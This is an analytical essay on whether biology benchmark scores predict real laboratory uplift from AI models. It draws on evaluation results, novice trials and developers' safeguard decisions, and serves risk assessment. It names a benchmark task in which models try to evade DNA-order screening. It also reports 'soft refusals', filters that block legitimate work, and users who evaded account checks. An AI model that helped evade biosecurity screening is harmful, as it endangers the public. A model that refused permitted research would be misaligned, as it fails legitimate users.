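The widest comparison of biological questions with agent tasks comes from Reflection AI, which in November 2026 published results for Beam and 12 other open-weight models. Each model attempted every question and task three times. Two of the four question sets cover general biology, the third is the text-only part of the VCT, and the fourth, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), covers laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens. Both agent tasks come from ABC-Bench. In one, the model plans how to divide a DNA sequence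 into pieces that a laboratory could reassemble. In the other, it tries to evade the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders.

| Test | Items | Beam | Beam's rank | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology questions | 200 | 48.5% | 8th | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| Advanced biology questions | 96 | 37.9% | 8th | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| VCT, text only | 107 | 52% | Tied 3rd | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
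| HPCT | 100 | 61% | 1st | 61% (Beam) |
| DNA design task | 10 | 82.1% | 11th | 100% (three models) |
| Screening task | 10 | 27.9% | 11th | 46.2% (Kimi K3) |

Beam's fall from first place to eleventh is weaker evidence than it looks that pathogen questions don't predict practical skill, because its lead on the HPCT was very small. Over 100 questions with three attempts at each, Beam gave 183 right answers, GLM-5.2 gave 182 (60.7%) and three more models gave 180 each (60%).

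The agent results are uncertain too, since each task has only ten targets. On the design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 completed attempts, and GLM-5.2 succeeded in all 30. If the two models were equally good and every attempt were independent, all five failures would be Beam's about 2% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that because three attempts at the same target aren't independent. Reflection AI also left out two attempts in which Beam ran out of time after repeatedly misusing a tool. Counting them as failures would lower Beam's score from 82% to 77%.

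Beam's low ranks on the agent tasks seem to come mostly from inconsistency. When only the best of three attempts counts, Beam solves all ten design targets, as do ten other models, and rises from eleventh to fifth on the screening task. As with pass@k in hacking tests, the ranking depends on whether a single failure counts against a model.

Another weakness of the screening scores is that the three language models that judged the submissions were also among the 13 under test. The marking scheme they used gave little or no credit to approaches it didn't list, and Beam often chose such approaches. No laboratory work followed, so nobody knows whether the approaches that earned credit would have worked better than those that didn't.

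The results for other models don't show a general conflict between question scores and task results. GLM-5.2 came first on the VCT, second on the HPCT and joint first on the design task. Kimi K3 led both general biology sets and the screening task. Beam came eighth on the general sets, which predicted its ranks on the agent tasks better than the pathogen questions did. The safest conclusion is that two models can score almost the same on pathogen questions, as Beam and GLM-5.2 did, and still differ in how reliably they complete a design task.

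Reflection AI also ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a laboratory plan for recreating a dangerous virus. Ten had help from Beam and ten from Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, but 17 of the 20 participants scored zero, and one person earned about 85% of the Kimi K3 group's points. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material help. But the trial couldn't measure uplift because no group was limited to ordinary web search, and ten people per model are too few to rule out that one novice in ten would benefit a lot.

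### Novices at a computer

A larger study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), did include such a control group. Biology novices answered questions and did computer tasks from eight benchmarks. Some could use several mid-2025 models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, while the control group had only the internet. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

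Novices' estimated accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17% with models, which is about three and a half times as high. The headline claim that they were 4.16 times more accurate uses a ratio of odds. Novices with models also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert baseline. The estimate comes from few people, since ten did all the multiple-choice and written questions and another 47 did the coding and agent tasks.

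Models working alone often beat novices who were using them. On LAB-Bench, the best model scored 60.5% alone, while novices using models scored 42.2%. On a set of molecular biology questions, the scores were 49.2% and 25.3%. So even when the task is only to answer questions, a model's own score can overstate what a novice will achieve with it. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, which suggests that some novices were rejecting correct answers.

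The models did not improve novices' results on one benchmark, a long virology design problem. The novices had received the key scientific paper, so they did not need a model to find it.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on laboratory work. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants. Here, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to two groups. One group of 77 could use models and the internet, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The novices worked in an equipped laboratory for four hours a day, five days a week, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

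The participants had five tasks that together approximate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The first was measuring small volumes of liquid. The three core tasks were keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool. The fifth was measuring RNA. Participants got goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

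The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the companies' safety classifiers were turned off. Hong and colleagues chose them for their scores on ProtocolQA, the VCT and a set of DNA assembly questions. METR (2026) points out that one of them, o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. If such scores carried over to the laboratory, the group with models should have done much better than the group without them.

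Participants with models were no more likely to complete the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in keeping cells alive, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference was significant (79.7% against 62.5%). But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks, and with four comparisons, at least one would show a result this strong by chance about 10% of the time.

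After seeing how few people finished the core tasks, Hong and colleagues decided to also combine the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimate that access to language models makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and they put the probability of any benefit at about 85%. This analysis is less reliable than one planned in advance. Participants with language models also got further through the procedures. At 21 of the 22 steps that staff tracked, more of them reached the step than participants without language models.

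### What the trial can't exclude

The trial doesn't show that the models were useless. For a typical task, the interval includes anything from a model making novices about a quarter less likely to succeed to making them 2.62 times as likely. For the whole core sequence, the observed ratio was 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The matching upper limits are a coincidence.

The study could easily have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. Detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% with 80% power would take roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times the actual group size. Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them.

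Modest gains on individual tasks could also compound. If three tasks each became 1.42 times as likely to succeed, independently of one another, the full sequence would become 1.42³ ≈ 2.9 times as likely to succeed. The direct result for the sequence makes a gain that large improbable for these novices and models. But the limit of 2.62 applies to what a model adds on one typical task, not on a longer project.

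An average can also hide a few people who benefit greatly. Hong and colleagues compared participants by reasoning ability, biology experience and previous use of language models, and found no group that benefited greatly. They could make this comparison only on the cell task, because too few people succeeded at the others. The trial included no trained biologists, who could judge a model's advice better and might gain more from it.

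The work was easier than a real attacker's in some ways, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because they couldn't study outside the sessions or ask another person for help. According to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, it isn't yet known whether such trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

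### Question scores beside laboratory results

Both studies of novices used models from mid-2025, so their results can be set side by side.

| Task | Where | Without models | With models |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT questions | Computer | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| HPCT questions | Computer | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| ABC-Bench design task | Computer | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Keeping cells alive | Laboratory | 55.3% | 68.8% |
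| All three core tasks | Laboratory | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The models raised scores four- or fivefold at the computer but had little or no visible effect in the laboratory. The cell task exaggerates this contrast, because a success rate of 55.3% can't double. Odds have no upper limit, and access to models multiplied the odds of success by about 7 on the VCT questions and by about 1.8 on the cell task, so a large gap remains.

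Experts had expected some of this gap, but not all. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey, taken before the results were known, of 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. According to Hong and colleagues, respondents predicted that 12% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 27% with them. The predicted rate more than doubles with models, which is a much smaller gain than on the questions but a much larger one than the trial found.

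The evidence is mixed on whether this is because laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which is the obvious explanation. Tacit knowledge is the practical know-how that people pick up by doing and watching. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which is consistent with this explanation. But more than half of the internet-only group kept cells alive, a task that Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because it requires tacit knowledge. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue more broadly in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals rely too much on lack of laboratory experience as a protection.

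The models' mistakes were at least part of the problem. On the DNA assembly task, they often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner than those without, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and also found that the advice was often wrong.

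This is hard to reconcile with the ABC-Bench result, in which novices assisted by models of the same generation scored 77.8% on a DNA design task at the computer. The computer task went to people with a technical background who could program, while the laboratory trial took mostly undergraduates, about half of them from outside biology and many from outside science altogether. The computer task also states the problem precisely and supplies the sequence. Experts write benchmark questions and include the crucial details, but participants in the laboratory had to work out what to ask, and a novice who leaves out a crucial detail may get a good answer to a question that doesn't match their problem.

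Participants who used the models more didn't do better on the cell task. Part of the work is judging by eye whether cells are healthy, yet 40% of the group never uploaded a picture. More skilled users might therefore have got more out of the same models. Like a poor harness in a hacking test, the participants may have limited what the models contributed to the task.

### Newer models

Follow-up work so far is mainly reanalysis. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 give more accurate advice than those in the trial, including on the DNA assembly task. Their organisation, SecureBio, develops several of the tests in this field, but Reflection AI's results support this finding. Of its 13 open-weight models, 11 solved every DNA design target at least once. Bad advice is therefore probably a smaller obstacle than it was in mid-2025. No published laboratory trial has used these models,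 so it is not known how many more novices would succeed with better advice. Reflection AI says it is in the early stages of running such trials.

Repeating the 2025 trial with newer models still wouldn't show whether a model with a higher VCT score helps people more than one with a lower score. Participants could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial measured the effect of having models at all. Comparing models would require a separate group for each one, and detecting a difference between two models would take even more people than detecting a doubling.

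## How far does the cyber comparison carry over to biological risk?

The cyber comparison gives good reason to distrust biological question scores, but it carries over only in part. A model that hacks can complete an attack by itself, while a model that knows virology usually needs a person to do the laboratory work. The argument by analogy runs as follows:

1. In cybersecurity, question scores failed to track hands-on performance.
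2. They failed because hacking takes execution, feedback and tools, and written questions test none of these.
3. Biological work depends on execution, feedback and tools at least as much as hacking does.
4. Biological question scores are therefore weak evidence of risk.

### Do the premises hold?

Cyber question scores partly tracked hands-on performance. Across mixed groups of models, WMDP-Cyber and SecEval scores each had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with Cybench scores. The question scores ranked models of similar strength poorly, and they couldn't show whether any model was dangerous. If biology follows the same pattern, WMDP-Bio can distinguish a weak model from a strong one, but it can't show which of two leading models would help an attacker more.

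Execution, feedback and tools also explain only part of the failure. GPT-4o lost 37 points on Ji and colleagues' questions when they removed the answer options, before it had to run any code. Better questions can reduce that part of the problem, and biology's troubleshooting tests include some. In Meta's tests, Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b scored almost the same on WMDP-Bio (86.4% and 86.3%), but gpt-oss-120b scored nine points higher on BioLP-bench and 13 points higher on the VCT. The cyber comparison therefore casts more doubt on recall questions than on troubleshooting questions, though neither kind shows what happens at a laboratory bench.

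The claim that biological work takes more than knowledge is well supported. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the processes behind biological and similar weapons as knowledge-intensive, skill-intensive and prone to failure, often with one or more bottleneck steps. This description is based on talks with biosecurity specialists. But knowledge is still one of the requirements, and questions do test it. A person can supply the skill, so a model could raise the risk without having any of the abilities that questions don't test.

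If question scores reveal little about how much practical help a model can give, we can't conclude from a high score that the model is dangerous, or from a score no higher than last year's that it is safe. The cyber comparison is therefore a reason to be more uncertain about biological risk, but not to lower our estimate of it.

### When a person does the work

Testers can measure what a model achieves alone in cybersecurity, but in biology they mostly need to know how much it helps its user (the uplift), which depends on who that user is. Suppose a project succeeds only if the plan is right and the bench work is good, and these are independent. A model raises the chance of a right plan from 20% to 90%.

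- For a novice with a 10% chance of doing the bench work well, the chance of success rises from 2% to 9%.
- For a trained biologist new to this kind of project, with an 80% chance, it rises from 16% to 72%.

The model's question score would be the same in both cases. Both people become 4.5 times as likely to succeed, but the model raises the novice's chance of success by seven percentage points and the biologist's by 56. Novices could still account for most of the added successes if more than eight of them tried for every biologist who did.

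Expert opinion is consistent with this. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a system that browses the web and runs code. Seven specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours using a version that didn't refuse requests. They expected it to particularly benefit graduate students and researchers from other disciplines who already had laboratory experience. They thought beginners would still need practical skills and judgement, and that some of the system's errors could set back even semi-experienced people by months. These are impressions, without a comparison group. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial had a comparison group but included no trained biologists.

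Because biological work still needs a human, what a question score implies depends on that person's skill. The score probably overstates the danger from novices, because they lack skills that answers can't provide. Knowledge may be what trained people lack, and in that case the score is better evidence of danger than it would be in cybersecurity. Developers' thresholds cover different groups. Anthropic's covers people with basic scientific or technical backgrounds. Meta has one threshold for low- and moderately skilled people and another for highly skilled people seeking high-impact weapons, and its question sets may suit the second better.

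The need for materials is a separate barrier. A bioengineering researcher argues in War on the Rocks' *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* that AI won't let anyone manufacture a virus without access to vital parts of the biology supply chain. This requirement lowers the risk from every model, whatever its score. OpenAI agrees in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that access to laboratories and sensitive materials remains a barrier, but adds that such barriers "are not absolute".

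### Slow, expensive feedback

A failed exploit usually produces an error message within seconds, whereas it may take days or weeks to learn that a biology experiment has failed, and the result may not show which step went wrong. In Kassianik and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek v4 Flash averaged 145 tool calls per hacking attempt, and the same number of experiments would take almost three years at one a week.

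This slows the training of models as well as the work of attackers. Developers can have a program grade huge numbers of hacking attempts and reinforce the successful ones, but they can't do this with cell cultures on a similar scale. Practical ability in biology should therefore lag behind scores on knowledge questions for longer than it did in cybersecurity. This is a reason to think high scores overstate the present danger.

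But slow feedback also makes it more valuable to get things right early. Suppose each attempt at an experiment has a 20% chance of working, and good advice raises that to 40%:

| Attempts the person can afford | Chance of at least one success at 20% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 59% | 87% |
| 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |

The advice adds 28 points for someone who can try only four times, but little for someone who can try 20 times, because they will succeed by trial and error anyway. A hacking model can make up for weak knowledge by trying many times, which a laboratory worker often can't do, so knowledge may matter more in biology than in hacking. This holds only if good answers on a test become good advice in practice, which often didn't happen in the 2025 laboratory trial.

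Better designs also reduce the need for feedback. According to War on the Rocks, the biggest recent change in designing proteins that bind to a target is that a larger share of the designs work. If that share rose from one in 100 to one in ten, a laboratory would need about ten tests per success instead of 100. Question sets written for chatbots don't measure this progress, much of which comes from specialised models trained on biological data.

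### What laboratory automation would change

Automated laboratories, in which robots carry out experiments from written instructions, would make biology more like hacking. A model could order an experiment, read the measurements and revise its plan, much as it does with a command line. Success would depend less on the user's manual skill and more on the model's ability to plan and recover from mistakes. Scores on knowledge questions would then leave out about as much of a model's practical ability as they do in cybersecurity. Developers could also train models on the results of harmless experiments.

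Automation wouldn't remove the delay, because cells would still need time to grow. A robot could test ten versions of a procedure at once, so four rounds would allow 40 attempts, but a mistake shared by all ten versions would ruin the whole round. The owner of an automated laboratory could also check customers and refuse suspicious orders, whereas a hacker can work from an ordinary computer.

Laboratory automation would help testers by letting them give a model a harmless laboratory task and score what it produced. This would be the closest biology could come to a CTF challenge. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence yet that an AI agent has run unsupervised experiments to create a dangerous pathogen.

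### Could the reassurance expire as quickly as it did in cyber?

The claim that models know about hacking but can't do it was accurate only briefly. In July 2025, OpenAI reported that none of its models could get through a simulated online retailer's network, even with hints. By November, the best published Cybench score had reached 82%, up from 10% in early 2024. Anyone who had relied on models' poor execution would have had to reconsider within months.

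Biology may follow a similar pattern for several reasons. AI models are already improving quickly at the parts of the work done on a computer. SecureBio found that ChatGPT Agent got a perfect score on its DNA design task in nearly every run, and by November 2026 most of the open-weight models that Reflection AI tested could solve every target at least once. Advice can also seem to improve suddenly to a user, because small errors add up in a plan as they do in a long attack. If a plan contains 20 independent details and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, only 36% of its plans are free of errors. If the model's score on single questions rises just four points, to 99%, then 82% of its plans are free of errors.

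Specialised models have gone further. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used models trained on genomes to design viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked in the laboratory. This shows that a computer design can lead to a working virus, but it doesn't demonstrate a weapon, because the viruses infect bacteria and people did the laboratory work.

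Some specialists expect a sudden change. "We're anticipating a Mythos moment for AI and Bio," Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told The Irish Times (*Artificial intelligence*, 2026), referring to the alarm over Claude Mythos's hacking ability. He thought a serious incident was possible within a year. Jassi Pannu of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted in Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026), said of attempts to predict AI capabilities, "We're constantly surprised." She was arguing for limits on access to sensitive pathogen data, and was concerned about future specialised models rather than ordinary chatbots.

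The argument against a similar rise in biology is that it lacks much of what drove the rise in hacking scores. Developers improved hacking with better harnesses and with training on tasks that a program could check. In a laboratory project, the user takes the place of the harness, and a new model doesn't improve the user's manual skill. Success on computer tasks has also failed to carry over to laboratory work before. ChatGPT Agent did nearly perfectly on the DNA design task in the same summer that novices in the laboratory trial were getting wrong sequences from other leading models.

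AI will probably improve at planning, design and troubleshooting about as quickly as it did at hacking, but more slowly at bench work unless automation spreads. In that case, people who already have laboratory skills would benefit first.

The change would also be harder to notice than it was in cybersecurity. Meta allowed ten attempts of up to 15 minutes at each of Cybench's 40 challenges, so a complete test takes at most 100 hours per model, and less if several attempts run at once. The laboratory trial took 153 people and eight weeks, and nobody has published a repeat with newer models, so its reassuring result from 2025 could already be out of date.

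### Two standards of evidence

Despite these problems, developers tend to test hacking with tasks and biology with questions. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared what eight developers disclosed about their tests of models such as GPT-5 and Grok 4. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI gave much detail on both subjects. All four used hands-on hacking challenges. In biology, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI relied mainly on multiple-choice or open-ended questions, while Anthropic also used agent tasks in virology.

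Meta's May 2026 assessment of Code World Model (CWM) included hands-on tests for cybersecurity but not for biology. For cybersecurity, Meta used the WMDP-Cyber question set and three hands-on tests: Cybench, ten practice machines from Hack The Box, and 12 private exploitation challenges. For biology, it used only question sets, though models had tools for two of them. Even Meta's own test of experimental design, built from 60 laboratory procedures for low-risk organisms, consists of 400 multiple-choice questions.

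| Model | WMDP-Bio | BioLP-bench | WMDP-Cyber | Cybench | Hack The Box, average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% | 15.9% | 70.5% | 7 of 40 | 54.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% | 25.0% | 61.4% | 11 of 40 | 41.9% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% | 12.5% | 69.0% | 10 of 40 | 53.7% |
| CWM | 78.1% | 17.7% | 63.6% | 10 of 40 | 41.0% |

Llama 4 Maverick has the highest score on WMDP-Bio and the lowest on Cybench. That proves little, because a model can know a lot of biology and still be bad at hacking. WMDP-Cyber is a fairer comparison because it also covers cybersecurity, and the models' order on it is almost the reverse of their order on Cybench, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But the best and worst Cybench scores differ by only four challenges. On the Hack The Box machines, the models' order nearly matches their order on WMDP-Cyber, with a correlation of 0.8.

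The Hack The Box test may have favoured knowledge. Meta told the models what types of flaw were present, and when a model failed a step, it received the answer and moved on to the next. No model took over any machine. The four models also differed in willingness to act. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b sometimes described a strategy without carrying it out, which Meta considers a possible "soft refusal".

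The mismatch didn't affect Meta's decision. The company asked whether releasing CWM would add to the risk from existing open models, and CWM didn't come first on any test in the table. Its biological scores can support that relative judgement but can't show whether the existing risk is acceptable. All four models scored above the human expert baseline on the VCT.

In its report on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI placed the system below its "High" threshold for cyber capability but treated it as High in biology despite mixed evidence. On hacking challenges and simulated networks, ChatGPT Agent did about as well as the earlier model o3. In biology, it beat the average human baseline on virology troubleshooting but did worse than the median scientist on open-ended questions about laboratory procedures.

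### Safeguards without proof

As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High. It had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it argued that several small improvements could together put a model over the threshold. It gave the same reason for treating GPT-5 as High the following month.

Anthropic had made a similar decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). This standard adds filters to block help with weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic "could not rule out the need" for these protections, and its policy requires them unless it has determined that a model is far enough below the danger threshold. Besides question scores, Anthropic had evidence that Claude Opus 4 did better than earlier models on virus acquisition tasks, and some outside testers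 found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried.

The precautionary reply to the analogy is that a weak proxy can justify safeguards without proving danger, if the possible harm is extreme and nobody may run the real test. Safeguards are worth having when

probability of danger × harm × share of the harm prevented > cost of the safeguards.

Suppose a dangerous model would cause an expected harm of 1,000 units and safeguards would prevent half of it. Suppose also that a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before testing, and that 95% of dangerous models score high on the knowledge questions, but so do 60% of harmless ones. By Bayes' rule, a high score raises the chance that the model is dangerous to only 7.7%, and a low score reduces it to 0.7%.

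| Cost of safeguards | Chance of danger that justifies them | After a low score (0.7%) | After a high score (7.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 0.2% | Use them | Use them |
| 10 units | 2% | Don't | Use them |
| 50 units | 10% | Don't | Don't |

If a precaution such as a filter has a downside of 10 units, even this weak question set is useful, because the score determines whether to use the filter. If the downside is 50 units, which might represent withholding the model altogether, a high score isn't enough to justify the precaution.

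The precautionary argument can also make the test irrelevant. If safeguards cost only 1 unit, a developer should use them whatever the score. Someone who would defend safeguards after any result because the possible harm is enormous isn't relying on the question scores.

### Critics and defenders

OpenAI's Boaz Barak acknowledged that the company couldn't be sure ChatGPT Agent would enable a novice to cause severe harm, but wrote on X that it would still have been "deeply irresponsible to release this model without comprehensive mitigations" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). A month earlier, OpenAI had argued that it wasn't acceptable to "wait and see whether a bio threat event occurs". It conceded that its assessments depend on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a weapon. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, called the High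 classification a "significant step".

*ChatGPT Agent*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, pointed out that the system performed similarly to past models such as o3. OpenAI's results mostly support this. The clearest gain came on ten advanced biology questions, of which ChatGPT Agent answered four and o3 averaged 1.5. But SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong, so a different model of equal ability might also have done better on them. OpenAI's argument about accumulating small gains may still hold, because OpenAI never claimed a large jump. But the similarity raises the question of why OpenAI had not given o3, which was already close to the threshold, the same classification.

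AI Lab Watch also criticised the safeguards, calling OpenAI's security standard vague and writing that a claim to have met it would be "basically unfalsifiable from the outside". If that is right, the public cannot check either the danger or the safeguards against it.

Anthropic's wording also left a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* "slightly confused" about the difference between a model that had reached ASL-3 and one that Anthropic treated as if it had. The practical difference is that Anthropic could later relax the protections if it found that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold.

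Other experts think the danger from chatbots is small. The Stanford bioengineer Drew Endy considers the effect of today's models on biosecurity risk relatively limited, though he says this could change as specialised biological models develop, according to Enikos' Greek summary of a *New York Times* article. In the calculation above, his view corresponds to a lower starting probability. If that probability were 1% instead of 5%, a high score would raise the chance of danger to only 1.6%, and safeguards costing 10 units would no longer be worthwhile.

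Safeguards also hinder legitimate research. Suppose one biology conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those but wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It would block about 1,000 harmless conversations for each malicious one it caught. Anthropic accepts that its filters sometimes block legitimate requests and gives vetted organisations exemptions. In its 2026 biodefence plan, OpenAI likewise proposes giving responsible defenders advanced capabilities while it develops safeguards and evidence.

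It's often impossible to tell a legitimate user from a malicious one. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes accounts that Anthropic closed in 2026 because researchers doing sensitive work had tried to hide their location and purpose. One had reportedly asked for help with a grant proposal on modifying a virus. Anthropic didn't know whether any of them meant harm. Some of the requests came through a platform whose users included virologists, so answers to questions may appeal even to people who already have laboratory skills. The cases don't show that Claude's help made any dangerous project more likely to succeed.

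Precautions by one company also achieve less if attackers can switch to another model. Reflection AI gave 13 open-weight models 398 high-risk biological requests that a model should refuse. Beam refused 64.6% of them while answering 97.2% of a separate set of harmless requests. Ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer of the high-risk requests. If a company's safeguards prevented only a twentieth of the harm instead of half because attackers could switch, safeguards costing 10 units would need a 20% chance of danger to be worthwhile, instead of 2%. The option to switch weakens the case for acting alone only if the other models are about as helpful as the protected one, and we can't tell that from their question scores.

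Anthropic's rule calls for stronger protection when tests can't rule out danger, whereas Reflection AI looks for evidence that a release adds to the danger. Reflection AI rated Beam's biological risk as "Limited" because it found no material increase over comparable open models and because there are practical barriers to making a weapon. Since biological question scores are weak evidence, two developers using these different rules could get the same results and make opposite decisions.
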